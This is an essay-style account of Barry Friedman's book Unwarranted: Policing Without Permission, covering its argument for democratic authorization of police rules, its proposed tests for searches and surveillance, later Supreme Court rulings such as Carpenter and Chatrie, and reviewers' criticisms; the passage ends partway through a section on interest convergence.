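# Barry Friedman's Unwarranted: Policing Without Permission and its reception

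## How the book came about and why it says policing lacks permission

*Unwarranted: Policing Without Permission*, published by Farrar, Straus and Giroux on 21 February 2017, is Barry Friedman's book about how the United States governs its police. Friedman, a professor of constitutional law at New York University, argues that American police search people, use force on them and watch them without rules that the public has approved in advance. He uses "policing" to cover any agency that may use force on people or put them under surveillance, from a town's patrol officers to the FBI and the National Security Agency. A short trade notice in Kirkus Reviews summarized the thesis as saying that policing is out of control and that the fault lies with the public rather than the police.

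### Origins

Friedman studied courts before he turned to policing. In *An Interview with Barry Friedman*, Jost (2017) summarizes Friedman's first book, *The Will of the People*, as an argument that the Supreme Court follows popular opinion more closely than scholars or laypeople suppose. Someone who holds that view has less reason than most to expect judges to stop police practices that voters tolerate.

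Accounts differ on when Friedman began *Unwarranted*. *Out-of-Control Policing* (2017), a judge's review of the book, repeats his remark that he started writing in 2012, when hardly anyone cared about policing. In a March 2017 question-and-answer piece from NYU Law, also titled *Unwarranted*, the interviewer said he had worked on the book for eight years, which would mean he began in about 2009. Perhaps the longer figure includes research. On either account, he was already at work in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents showing that the government had secretly collected Americans' phone and internet records in bulk. In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, a black teenager. Protests followed, and the country watched police with military equipment aim their weapons at civilians. Friedman told NYU Law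 that both events surprised him.

The Snowden spying scandal and the shooting also shaped Friedman's argument. In *Unwarranted*, Friedman (2017) treats them as one problem, though most people saw them as separate, because in both, officials with dangerous powers had decided for themselves how to use them. The Snowden leaks also led him to found the Policing Project, a nonprofit at NYU School of Law, in 2015.

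Friedman and Ponomarenko (2015) first set out the argument in *Democratic Policing*, an article of some eighty pages published in the *NYU Law Review* that December. Maria Ponomarenko was then a policing fellow at the law school. They claim that a policing agency may act only with democratic authorization, either from a specific statute or from a rule made through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues the final rule. Small towns might need some simpler substitute. They did not present the idea as new. President Johnson's crime commission had recommended public police rules in 1967, and the law professors Kenneth Culp Davis and Anthony Amsterdam argued for them in the years after. The earlier writers had not explained why so little came of the idea. Much of the article tries to explain this, and the book presents the explanation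 to general readers.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and sets the conditions for warrants. A warrant is a judge's advance approval of a particular search or seizure. Both warrants and arrests require probable cause, which is a factual basis for suspicion. The exclusionary rule keeps evidence that police obtained illegally out of a criminal trial. Qualified immunity protects an officer from paying damages unless earlier court decisions had clearly established the right the officer violated.

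### The Carters, the tangerines and the numbers

The book opens with a traffic stop in Maryland. Charles and Etta Carter, aged 65 and 64, were driving a rental van home to Philadelphia on their fortieth wedding anniversary, with their newly married daughter's belongings in the back. A state police corporal pulled them over, said Charles had been weaving, and called for a drug dog. Officers unloaded everything onto the road, unscrewed panels of the van, and opened a sealed bag of peanuts, but found nothing. When Etta stood up to ask for a toilet, they threatened to handcuff the couple, and she wet herself. Macmillan's *Introduction*, the publisher's online copy of the opening pages, has the full story.

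The aftermath matters more to Friedman's argument than the stop. The superintendent of the state police testified that, as far as he knew, his troopers had done nothing inappropriate or against state policy. Internal investigators found no wrongdoing either. Friedman deliberately waits until much later in the introduction to mention that the Carters are African American, because he thinks that although policing falls hardest on minorities and the poor, more people will act if they see that it can affect them too.

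Friedman also compares Florida's rules on police searches with its rules on citrus. Officers in several parts of the country have carried out vaginal and anal searches at the roadside on very thin pretexts, in one case without changing gloves between two women. Florida's statutes on searches without a warrant contain little detail, yet the state has an administrative code for citrus, with guidelines for telling a Murcott Honey Tangerine from a tangelo. Friedman asks readers which subject deserves the rules. The comparison slightly overstates his case, because court decisions under the Fourth Amendment do limit roadside searches. But nobody voted on those decisions, and they settle only what the Constitution forbids.

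The introduction also gives figures, now about a decade old. State and local police made more than 8 million searches of pedestrians and cars a year. SWAT teams, the heavily armed units that departments once kept for hostage-takings and snipers, carried out 50,000 to 80,000 raids a year. Police killed almost 1,000 people in 2015, a tenth of whom were unarmed. Friedman says that the search figure comes from a rough analysis and that no one knows for sure how many raids there are. In their 2015 article, he and Ponomarenko had given "as many as 50,000" raids, which is the low end of the book's range. This uncertainty is part of his complaint. After Ferguson, the director of the FBI asked his staff how many of the people police had shot were African American, and they could not tell him.

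### How the police escaped public control

American cities set up regular police forces in the mid-nineteenth century, and political machines soon ran many of them. New York's police collected graft for Tammany Hall, the party organization that dominated the city, and helped it cheat in elections. Reformers concluded that politicians had too much control over the police. In 1931 the Wickersham Commission, a national inquiry into criminal justice, blamed the public's wish to control the police for much of the incompetence and corruption it found. It proposed civil service protection for all officers, from the chief down.

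Reform weakened the political machines' control over the police, but it also left the public with no regular say in how officers did their work. The timing was bad because the rest of government was moving in the opposite direction. By the 1930s few people still trusted experts in other agencies to make policy without rules, and in 1946 Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, which opened federal rulemaking to public comment.

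Police stayed outside that system partly because rulemaking law covers rules that change people's rights or duties. Formally, the police don't change anyone's rights; they choose how to enforce existing criminal laws. A policy of sending a SWAT team instead of knocking therefore counts as an internal matter, however much it affects the people inside. When researchers first went out with patrols in the 1950s, they found that officers on the beat were making the real rules as they worked. The 1967 commission and several model codes tried to change this, but the movement faded as crime rose and politics turned conservative.

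### Legislatures and departments

Legislatures could still step in at any time, but Friedman and Ponomarenko argue that they have little political incentive to do so. Legislators don't want to look soft on crime, and police and prosecutors lobby well and seldom want more regulation. The people whom police stop most are disproportionately poor, young and from minorities, and they have little political influence. Most voters can imagine being victims of crime far more easily than being suspects. When everyone bears the burden, as with street cameras, each person's loss is too small to make them organize against it.

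So legislatures pass laws when an industry asks for them or when a scandal is bad enough. *The People's Job*, a review on the literary website Chapter 16, retells one of the book's scandals. In 2008 five officers with submachine guns and a battering ram stormed the home of Cheye Calvo, the mayor of Berwyn Heights, Maryland. They shot and killed his two dogs, questioned the family for hours, and left without grounds for an arrest. Maryland responded with a law requiring police to report how often they used SWAT teams, and the reporting lasted from 2010 to 2014.

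Friedman and Ponomarenko address the objection that the public already controls the police because mayors appoint and dismiss police chiefs and voters elect sheriffs. They reply that voters who want more policing in general often dislike particular tactics once they hear of them. Seattle's police bought two drones without telling the city council, and residents were angry enough that the mayor ordered the department to give them away. Durham, North Carolina, and Austin, Texas, required written consent for some searches after data showed that officers had singled out minority drivers. These examples support the reply, but each followed a public controversy, so they are weaker evidence of what voters would choose when there is no controversy, or just after a murder.

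Police departments write rules for themselves, some of them in long manuals, but the coverage is uneven. In 2015 Chicago's police had orders on force, strip searches, and the seizure of vehicles and boats, but almost no limits on the use of informants. The department's rules on routine stops also exempted searches that the person had agreed to. Hardly any departments invite public comment on draft rules, and many don't publish the final versions. When the American Civil Liberties Union asked 255 agencies for records on SWAT raids, nearly half refused.

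Friedman's main example of secrecy is the stingray, a device that imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and police can detect them. It picks up bystanders' phones as well as the suspect's. The FBI had local departments sign non-disclosure agreements before they used it, and according to the digital-rights group EFF, authorities dropped criminal charges rather than answer judges' questions about the equipment. *The Success of Police Reform*, a commentary by a criminal justice professor, says the lesson of the book's first chapter is that citizens and members of Congress from both parties forced disclosure of the device, and the Justice Department then told its agents to get warrants. Friedman concludes that disclosure changes policy. Here it did so only in part, because the department wrote the new policy itself, the warrant requirement applied to federal agents, and existing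 agreements with local police did not change.

### What judges see

Because legislatures don't act and police departments write their own rules, the job of restraining the police falls to the courts. Judges review a search or shooting after it has happened, and they decide only whether it violated the Constitution. They don't normally decide whether a tactic works or whether its benefits justify the harm to the people it is used on.

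Judges also see a skewed selection of cases. Most Fourth Amendment disputes reach court because a defendant asks the judge to exclude evidence, which happens only when the search found some. Officers at the Buffalo airport once testified that they had stopped 600 people in a year and arrested ten. Those ten might end up in front of a judge, but the other 590 had nothing to suppress. A judge who hears one of the ten cases therefore sees that the tactic caught a criminal, but not that it failed more than 98 percent of the time. The judge also knows that ruling against the police may free someone plainly guilty. Both pressures push judges toward approving the search, and their approval also applies to everyone whom police later treat the same way.

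This is the "biased sample" of Friedman's third chapter. By one estimate in the article, more than 70 percent of Fourth Amendment appeals come from requests to exclude evidence. For consent searches, the share is 96 percent.

Friedman calls the consent that drivers give to police searches a farce. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that police may search without a warrant or probable cause if the person they ask agrees voluntarily, and that officers need not mention that refusal is an option. Friedman's introduction reports that Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search in the first half of 2006, and three said no. In the second half of the year, according to a footnote to the article, drivers refused 613 of 16,672 requests, which is still under 4 percent. Drivers in an Ohio study said they had agreed because they thought they had no choice.

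Innocent people can sue for damages, which ought to correct the bias, but few do. A suit takes a lot of money and time, and most people who have been through a humiliating search would rather forget it. When people do sue, judges often grant the officer qualified immunity because no earlier case in the same jurisdiction had nearly identical facts. If the plaintiff wins, the officer's employer usually pays, and studies suggest that governments do so without making the department change anything. Some people cannot even get a hearing. In 1983 the Supreme Court refused to let Adolph Lyons, whom Los Angeles police had put in a chokehold, challenge the practice, because he could not show that they would do it to him again.

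Much surveillance never goes before a judge because the law does not count it as a search. One reason is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company or another person.

### Rules first

Friedman's remedy is democratic policing, which requires that rules exist before officers act, that the public have a chance to take part in making them, and that anyone be able to read them. He told Jost that American debate focuses on back-end accountability, meaning review after something has gone wrong, and he puts body cameras and civilian review boards in that category. He wants front-end accountability, where the public sets the rules first, as it does for most of government.

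Jost asked why black and Hispanic Americans should trust majority rule to protect them from profiling. Friedman answered that the courts were not protecting them well either, that legislatures which take up the subject tend toward equal treatment, and that judges would remain as a backstop. This answer is more hopeful than proven, given what he says elsewhere about whom legislators listen to. He and Ponomarenko have firmer answers on secrecy. They say police may keep operational details secret, such as where to hide a listening device, but have no such reason to hide the rule on which crimes justify one and who must approve it. Small departments are a harder problem. The median local department has eight full-time officers and cannot run a federal-style rulemaking, so they suggest model rules that towns can adapt, and local boards like those for zoning and schools.

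Friedman wants the courts to make reluctant legislatures act. Although he devotes a chapter to why courts can't judge policing, he is asking them for something easier here. Even a judge who is badly placed to weigh the value of drones against the loss of privacy can check whether a legislature has ever authorized police to fly them. Friedman wants courts to ask that first in every case, and to read old, general grants of power narrowly. A law that tells police to enforce the criminal code, passed long before drones existed, would not cover drones. The police would have to go to the legislature, which would debate the question in public, and a court could still strike down the resulting law.

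Some state courts have ruled against police roadblocks that no statute clearly authorized. The Utah Highway Patrol, which had statutory power to regulate traffic, set up a roadblock and caught a driver named Sims with a kilo of cocaine. The Utah courts threw out the evidence in 1991, and again in a related tax case in 1992, because no statute clearly allowed police to stop drivers they did not suspect of anything. Oregon's supreme court ruled the same way on roadblocks.

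Friedman and Ponomarenko would also reward public process by having courts defer more to tactics that have been through it than to those that have not. The Supreme Court had an early chance to move that way in 1973, when it decided two cases about searches of people under arrest. In one, a police department rule expressly authorized the search, while in the other, from Florida, the local department had no policy on the matter. The justices said the difference was irrelevant. Amsterdam thought that if they had treated it as important, they would have done more for the Fourth Amendment than anyone since 1761, when the Boston lawyer James Otis argued against the British Crown's general search warrants.

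## The book's rules for searches, profiling and surveillance technology

A law that authorizes a search may still violate the Constitution, so a court that finds one has another question to answer. In the second and third parts of *Unwarranted*, Friedman sets out what the police should then have to show. He condenses his rules for searches into one paragraph, which the law professor Mary Anne Franks quotes in full in her review of the book, *Unpoliced*. With authorization put first, a judge would work through them like this:

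1. Did a statute or a public rule authorize the police to do this? If not, they lose, and the court can stop there.
2. Did they suspect someone of a particular crime? If so, they needed probable cause, and a warrant if there was time to get one. A stop-and-frisk requires only reasonable suspicion, but the officer must still say what the crime was.
3. If they suspected nobody, did they search everyone, or choose people truly at random?
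4. If they searched only one group, can the government show that the problem is more common in that group than elsewhere, and common enough to justify burdening its innocent members?

*Out-of-Control Policing* says that courts usually skip the first question. Friedman made the legal case for the others at greater length in an article with Cynthia Benin Stein, a practicing lawyer. *The Success of Police Reform* notes that his co-written articles closely track the book.

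### When the police suspect someone

*Redefining What's "Reasonable"* (Friedman and Stein, 2016) starts from a gap in the Fourth Amendment, which sets conditions for warrants but does not specify when the police need one. For much of the twentieth century, courts filled the gap by presuming that a search without a warrant was unreasonable. This rule was clear, though the police did not always obey it.

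The presumption began to give way after an arrest in Cleveland on Halloween 1963. Detective Martin McFadden watched John Terry and another man pace up and down and peer into a store window. He thought they were planning a robbery and asked their names. When they mumbled a reply, he patted Terry down and found a revolver. McFadden hardly had probable cause, since store windows, as the Supreme Court remarked, "are made to be looked in." But the case reached the justices in 1968, when crime was rising and presidential candidates were attacking them as soft on it, and Friedman and Stein think there was little chance that the justices would let Terry go. The Court weighed the need for the search against the intrusion and held that an officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that would lead a reasonable person to think the suspect had committed a crime or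 was about to. The officer may also frisk the suspect for weapons if he seems armed and dangerous.

The justices described the question in *Terry v. Ohio* as quite narrow. In later cases they used the same kind of balancing as in *Terry* to approve searches of schoolchildren's bags, government workers' desks and probationers' homes on less than probable cause. They then approved drug tests and roadblocks that involved no suspicion of anyone.

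Friedman and Stein object that a balancing test gives officers and the public little idea of what the law allows. They also doubt that judges do the balancing well. A 1993 study they cite found little relationship between the Court's view of how intrusive a search was and ordinary people's view.

Their own test starts with the question anyone being searched would ask, "Why me?" A search is unreasonable unless the government has an adequate answer. Probable cause is an adequate answer because it gives the police a reason to enter one house rather than the house next door. When the police seek a warrant, a judge with no stake in the investigation checks that answer. Officers can now apply for warrants electronically from the street, so they can less often say that they had no time to get one.

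Officers could still stop and frisk people on a lower standard, but they would have to name the crime they suspect. McFadden could have done so, but an officer who stopped a teenager for looking nervous could not. Friedman and Stein also accept that weaker grounds may be enough for some searches of schoolchildren, government employees and convicts, because these groups have a special relationship with the state.

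### When they suspect nobody

Suspicion doesn't help with airport screening, because screeners are there to discourage people from bringing bombs and don't think any particular passenger has one.

Friedman thinks that policing increasingly works this way. Police used to respond mainly to crimes that someone had committed or was about to commit. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, agencies put much more effort into stopping plots before they began, and new technology let them collect and search far more information. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman describes agencies that use large databases to predict where crime will occur, or mine them for evidence of it, with no suspect in mind. A detective investigating a burglary has reason to look at a few people, but police trying to prevent burglaries have to watch everybody who might commit one. This is why he writes in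 the book that policing has become "regulatory," and that "we have all become its targets."

The Supreme Court has tried to sort suspicionless searches by purpose, allowing those that serve a "special need" beyond ordinary crime control. On that basis it has accepted roadblocks for immigration checks and drunk driving, but in 2000 it struck down drug roadblocks in Indianapolis because their main purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime. The dissenters replied that police had also arrested drunk drivers at the roadblocks the Court accepted.

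Friedman and Stein care less about the purpose of a stop than about how officers pick the people they stop. A roadblock that stops every car, or every tenth car, leaves no room for an officer's whims or prejudices. Their rule is stricter than the Court's wherever officers now choose by instinct, but it may be looser for drug checkpoints. A checkpoint that a legislature had approved and that stopped every driver would seem to pass, although they allow that the Fourth Amendment may ban some searches altogether.

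Friedman has two further reasons for wanting suspicionless searches to cover everyone. First, searching everyone costs the government money, so its willingness to pay is evidence that it thinks the search is worthwhile. Second, when enough voters are searched, they can make the government stop, and if they put up with the search instead, they presumably think it is worth the trouble.

Both reasons are strong at an airport, where screening is expensive and every passenger has to queue. They are weaker for cameras and databases. Recording one more car costs almost nothing, so a government can collect everyone's data without being confident that the program works, and people seldom complain about something they haven't noticed. Friedman's own explanation of why legislatures neglect street cameras undercuts his faith in voters here. Prior authorization is also more important for data than for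 roadblocks, because a public debate over the program may be the only time most people hear about it.

### When they search one group

Governments often want to search some people and not others, without suspecting any of them individually. Friedman doesn't rule this out, but he wants courts to demand evidence, which they generally have not done in profiling cases.

Suppose police in a city of 100,000 propose to search all 10,000 residents of one district for illegal guns. Good surveys show that 2 in 1,000 people in the district carry an illegal gun, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the rest of the city. Illegal carrying is twice as common there, so the police have met the first part of the test. But the search would catch 20 people and burden 9,980 innocent ones, or 499 for every offender. It would also miss most of the guns, because 90 of the city's 110 offenders live elsewhere.

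If both rates were a hundred times higher, the district's rate would still be double the rate elsewhere, but one resident in five would have an illegal gun, and the police would search only four innocent people for each offender. The comparison between the groups is the same in both cases, so it can't settle whether the search is justified. That depends on how many innocent people are searched, how unpleasant the search is, and how much harm it prevents. In his summary of the test, Friedman doesn't say how common the offense must be, so a judge would still have to do some of the weighing that Friedman criticizes, though with figures the government would have to produce.

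When Jost asked why the country shouldn't have a universal DNA database, Friedman applied the same reasoning. He said that if the state collects DNA, it should do so from everyone or from people who are more likely than average to be guilty of a specific type of crime. He thinks police take DNA from people they arrest because legislatures find it easy to gang up on arrestees. Nobody has evidence, he said, that a particular arrestee is more likely than anyone else to have committed some unsolved crime. Since his test requires the government to produce that evidence, the lack of it alone would make the practice fail.

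Friedman and Stein would judge group searches under the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment by the law. Courts apply it most strictly to distinctions of race, though they have typically ignored it in policing cases. Racial profiling in stop-and-frisk may not even pass the first part of the evidence test. *Unpoliced* notes that *Unwarranted* cites studies in which minorities were less likely than white people to be carrying drugs or other contraband. Such studies often count what officers find on the people they search, who are not a random sample of any group, so they are better evidence that officers choose badly whom to search than of how common contraband is in the population.

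### Data that companies hold

All these rules apply only if the police have carried out a search, and under the third-party doctrine a court may find that they haven't. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a ruling on phone-location data, the Supreme Court traced the doctrine to two cases from the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the justices held that a bank customer could not expect privacy in his checks and deposit slips, because he had given them to the bank and taken the risk that it would pass them on. Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, they applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone customer dials.

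People now keep their letters, photographs and diaries on companies' servers, often without knowing whether a file is on the phone or in the cloud. If giving something to a company ends its protection, hardly any private material is still protected. *Out-of-Control Policing*, written by a judge, agrees with Friedman that this rule, the third-party doctrine, makes no sense in these conditions.

Friedman would also apply the distinction between suspicion-based and suspicionless searches to data. The government could collect records in bulk if a law authorized it in advance and the collection covered everyone without discrimination. When officers looked up a particular person because they suspected him of a crime, they would need probable cause and a warrant.

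Under the book's rules, a city that wanted cameras at its road junctions to read every passing license plate and store the time and place would first need an ordinance. An old statute telling the police to enforce the traffic laws would not be enough. The American Law Institute's *Barry Friedman Quoted in New York Times* lists questions he raised about location data, including how much the police can get, how long they may hold it and whether they may share it with other agencies. The council could answer all of these in the ordinance. Because the cameras record people not suspected of anything, they would have to cover the whole city or a random selection of junctions. If the police put them only around public housing, they would be searching a particular group and would need evidence to justify singling it out.

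Suppose a detective wants to know where one man's car was on the night of a murder. He needs a warrant because he has singled someone out, even though the city already has the record. This arrangement puts the strongest protection on looking up records and makes collecting them fairly easy. The risk is that a later council could drop the warrant requirement and would then have years of records of everyone's movements.

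Suppose the detective has no suspect and asks for every car that passed the murder scene within an hour. This request is hard to classify because he is investigating a particular crime, not running a general prevention program, but has no reason to suspect any one driver. *Chatrie* raised the same difficulty with phones.

### *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

Phone companies record which masts a phone connects to, which gives them a rough log of where its owner has been. Police investigating a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores obtained such records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), decided the year after the book came out, the Supreme Court held that getting seven days of these records is a search, and that police generally need a warrant for it. The Court reasoned that the records reveal far more than a list of dialed numbers does,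 and that people don't really choose to share them, because modern life is hardly possible without a phone. It added that the tracking covers everyone, so police can retrace the past movements of someone they had no interest in at the time.

For these records, the Court had reached the same rule as Friedman for looking up an individual. The case also shows why authorization can't be the only test. Police lost even though a 1994 federal law let them get the records with a court order that did not require probable cause.

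*Carpenter* left the two 1970s cases in place and did not decide whether police could take less than a week of data without a warrant. Many people had hoped for a revision of the third-party doctrine but did not get one, according to *Carpenter Fails to Cabin Katz as Miller Grinds to a Halt*. Friedman responded to the ruling with an op-ed. The ALI Adviser summarizes it as asking for rules that keep the uses of police technology people approve of and sharply limit the risks. Others thought the ruling had come too late, and *Policing in a Democracy Without Privacy*, a review of the book, treats privacy as doomed despite it.

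*Chatrie* concerned a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were near a crime. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, but the police could not identify him. They got a warrant for data from Google's Location History, a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine of those users, got two hours of location data on them with no geographic limit, and then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

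On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, held that it did not matter that the police took only two hours of data or that Chatrie had switched the service on. People do not give up their privacy, she wrote, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result, but because he considered the data Chatrie's own property. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court.

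The ruling makes part of the book out of date, because the third-party doctrine no longer removes protection from phone-location records. It also supports much of what Friedman wrote about the cloud. Kagan compared Location History to emails, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Gorsuch asked whether his colleagues meant to give the doctrine "a quiet burial," but they did not overrule the bank case. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito asked how phone locations could be protected when bank records, which may show a visit to a psychiatrist or a gift to a religious organization, are not.

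The law on license plates is also unsettled. In 1983 the Court said a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements, and Kagan distinguished that case partly because phones go into homes and doctors' offices. But in 2012 five justices said that tracking a car by GPS for a long time was a search. The detective in the imaginary city might therefore not need the warrant Friedman would require.

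"Why me?" is a useful question about the part of *Chatrie* that the Court left open. Being near the robbery was a reason to look at each of the 19 users, but a weak one, because most of them presumably had nothing to do with it. The warrant gave the officers almost no guidance on how to choose among them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held the later stages of the search unconstitutional because a judge did not supervise them. She pointed out that the officers had at first asked for more data on all 19, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Friedman and Stein share this worry about officers' discretion.

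Kagan addressed the constitutional question without asking whether a legislature had ever approved geofence warrants. Google had worked out the three-stage procedure with law enforcement officials, so the rule was made in advance but without the public's involvement. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Alito argued that legislatures have the main responsibility for regulating new methods of investigation, which sounds close to Friedman's position. But where the legislature has done nothing, Alito would have let the police get this data without a warrant, while Friedman would make them wait for a law.

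The decision probably won't help Chatrie himself, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), because courts admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. Google moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer these warrants. But many other apps, such as Starbucks's, still collect locations, and police will now normally need a valid warrant to get that data. NC Criminal Law adds that the ruling may affect warrants used to find out from Google who searched for particular terms, and that it is still unclear whether anyone can draft a geofence warrant that satisfies the Fourth Amendment.

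## How reviewers and scholars judged the book

The first reviewers of *Unwarranted* wrote before the Supreme Court decided *Carpenter*, when Donald Trump was a more pressing subject than police access to phone records. Friedman dated his preface June 2016, but by the time the book came out, Trump was president and people were talking about a "war on cops."

In *The Case for Police Reform From Within*, Bill Keller (2017) reviewed the book for the *New York Times* together with Franklin Zimring's *When Police Kill*. He thought Trump's Washington might dismiss both books as products of "progressive academic hothouses," and he defended Friedman and Zimring as reputable scholars who respected good policing. A notice from the American Law Institute quotes him calling Friedman's book the "broader and more accessible" of the two. Kirkus gave the book a starred review, and Publishers Weekly called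 it the definitive guide to contemporary policing. The publisher's description lists a Silver Gavel Award from the American Bar Association.

Friedman writes that the judiciary "should be ashamed" of its record on policing, yet some of the warmest praise for the book came from a federal judge, Lee Rosenthal. In *Out-of-Control Policing*, she called the book fun to read and summed up the courts' performance as "D minus. D at best." She told fellow judges that they might disagree with Friedman's reading of the cases but should hear him out.

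Rosenthal complained that the book has relatively little on the use of force. Many of the police cases that trial judges handle are what she calls "swearing-match" claims, in which a plaintiff, often without a lawyer, says officers used too much force and the officers deny it. This is a serious gap, since the Ferguson shooting is half of Friedman's own account of why policing needs permission. The question "Why me?" helps a judge decide whether officers should have searched a man at all, but it helps much less when he says they broke his arm for nothing and they say he was fighting them.

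### Majority rule and violent crime

Matt Welch of the libertarian magazine *Reason* reviewed the book for the *Wall Street Journal*. In *Book Aims to Roll Back Surveillance and Force Via More Democracy*, a note for *Reason* excerpting his review, he called the book "very useful and damning." But in a passage reprinted by the website Book Marks, he described a paradox that Friedman "can't quite power through." Welch found it odd to prescribe more democratic politics when it had produced some of the country's worst policing policies.

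Friedman knows this, and Welch found noticeable exasperation in the concluding chapter, where Friedman addresses it. He responds partly by challenging critics to name something better. He argues that courts have failed and are even less accountable to voters than the police are. He also thinks voters choose well once they hear about a particular practice. After Ferguson, many communities and a few states limited the military equipment their police could have, with support from both parties.

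Michael O'Connor, a law professor who reviewed the book for the Catholic magazine America, found Friedman "more hopeful than convincing." He had represented people on death row for almost two decades and had seen what majorities want done to criminal suspects. He proposes changing who becomes a judge instead. Most federal judges used to be prosecutors or lawyers for wealthy clients, so he wants the legal profession to insist that at least one candidate considered for every vacancy has mainly represented poor people and minorities. Such judges might be more skeptical of the police, but they would still mostly see searches that found something, and elected politicians would still have to appoint them.

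Washington, D.C., is a hard case for Friedman. In *The Success of Police Reform*, criminal justice professor Marvin Zalman summarizes James Forman's history of the city from the 1970s. Black residents had recently won political power, crime had risen, and the city debated its response in public. It rejected decriminalizing marijuana, partly because black residents distrusted the white liberals who proposed it. It also passed the strictest gun laws in the country, with mandatory minimum sentences that fell on black defendants. People who had themselves been arrested or convicted rarely took part in the debates.

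These were criminal laws, not rules for police, so they don't test Friedman's proposal directly. Still, they show that public debate can end in harsher policy even when the people who will bear the burden belong to the majority. Zalman adds that zero-tolerance policing surely had majority support at its height. He also notices an ambiguity in Friedman's position. If one city votes to keep its armored vehicles and drones and another votes to give them up, democratic policing as a method permits either choice, yet Friedman's chapters on searches plainly favor restraint. Friedman can reply that constitutional limits apply whatever the voters decide, but those limits depend on the judges he describes as failures.

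Scholars still disagree about how far democracy is to blame for the failures of American criminal justice. In *Criminal Justice in Divided America* (2025), David Sklansky argues that populist democracy was a significant cause of those failures, which have in turn damaged democracy. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship, he still thinks that democracy, properly defined and carried out, could help repair both. He thus agrees with Welch about the history and with Friedman about the remedy, but leaves open which kinds of participation would help.

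Jill Leovy, a journalist who wrote a book about murder in Los Angeles, thinks Friedman makes the public's fear of crime look less reasonable than it was. In *Robocops and Robbers*, her review in The American Scholar, she points out that he mentions the rise in urban crime in the 1960s and 1970s and then moves on to the *fear* of crime. The homicide rate in the 1970s was nearly twice that of recent years. She also objects that he relies on lawsuits, newspaper clippings and one-sided anecdotes. O'Connor replies, in effect, that nobody has collected better data on many police practices.

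Leovy then challenges Friedman's test for group searches. Black Americans are many times more likely than white Americans to commit homicide and to die by it, and she asks why that wouldn't justify profiling. The second half of the test concerns how common the offense is within the group, and almost nobody in any group commits murder, so the disparity wouldn't be enough. Her criticism applies more to the book's tone than to its rules, since she doesn't want mass profiling either. She argues that when the state treats people as risks and fails to respond to crimes against them, they settle disputes themselves, and more of them die.

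### Can anyone write rules for a traffic stop?

Law professors examined the book at greater length two years later. The spring 2019 issue of the *New England Law Review* (volume 53) was a symposium on *Unwarranted*, with articles by Susan Klein and Chloe Teeter, by Mary Anne Franks, and by Zalman. The table of contents lists no reply from Friedman.

Klein and Teeter, in *Policing in a Democracy Without Privacy*, doubt that anyone can write the rules Friedman wants. In July 2015 a Texas trooper stopped Sandra Bland for failing to signal a lane change. When she refused to put out her cigarette, he ordered her out of the car, and the argument ended in her arrest. Three days later she killed herself in jail. Klein and Teeter ask whether a rule to prevent this would cover cigarettes, chewing gum, or an officer's tone of voice. During the search that opens the book, police refused to let the Carters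 use a toilet, and Klein and Teeter ask whether a rule on toilets would depend on the driver's age or medical condition. A rulebook that covered everything would be enormous, and no officer could remember it.

Klein and Teeter are right that nobody can script a roadside conversation, but a rule can determine whether it takes place. The Texas police would have needed no policy on cigarettes if they had told troopers not to stop drivers merely for failing to signal. A time limit on roadside searches would have helped the Carters regardless of Etta's health. Klein and Teeter expect that legislators would soon add many exceptions to such simple rules, often for good reasons. Yet one of their own examples is a simple rule that has lasted. The Supreme Court lets officers order people out of any stopped car without having to show danger.

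That rule favors the police. Klein and Teeter's better argument is that most people identify more with officers than with the people officers stop, so they expect legislatures and review boards to write rules Friedman wouldn't like. The consent rules in Durham and Austin are counterexamples, though both followed a public controversy. Elsewhere the public may not be involved at all. More than 3,000 police agencies buy policy manuals and training bulletins from one private company, Lexipol. Klein and Teeter think its rules are no worse than what departments write for themselves, and perhaps better. Friedman would see both as rules that nobody outside the police had debated.

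Klein and Teeter also criticize Friedman for worrying about the wrong thing. Privacy, they write, is "a deadman walking," because people carry phones, buy listening devices for their kitchens and pass cameras all day. They see some good in this surveillance. They expect recordings to help judges and juries decide what happened at a stop, and they cite the law professor Bennett Capers, who argues that watching everyone would reduce the singling out of black and brown people. To protect what privacy is left, they would decriminalize victimless crimes and let police search on weaker evidence when the crime is more serious.

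Klein and Teeter predicted in their review that the Supreme Court would not extend *Carpenter* and might not even stick to it, but in *Chatrie* the justices extended it to two hours of phone data. They also describe the book as focused on officers' discretion on the street, although its last four substantive chapters cover surveillance technology, data held by companies, government databases and national security. If the police are going to have recordings of everybody, it matters more who may search them and for what. Capers's argument, which is close to Friedman's view that suspicionless searches should cover everyone, depends on the technology treating people alike. But Klein and Teeter cite a study in which commercial face-analysis systems misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and under 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

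### Whose interests converge?

Friedman withheld the Carters' race so that he could appeal to the self-interest of readers who don't expect trouble from the police. He takes the idea from the legal scholar Derrick Bell, who called it interest convergence. Mary Anne Franks, in *Unpoliced*, points out that Bell meant it largely as a warning. Bell argued that white Americans supported civil rights while it served their interests and would stop when it no longer did.

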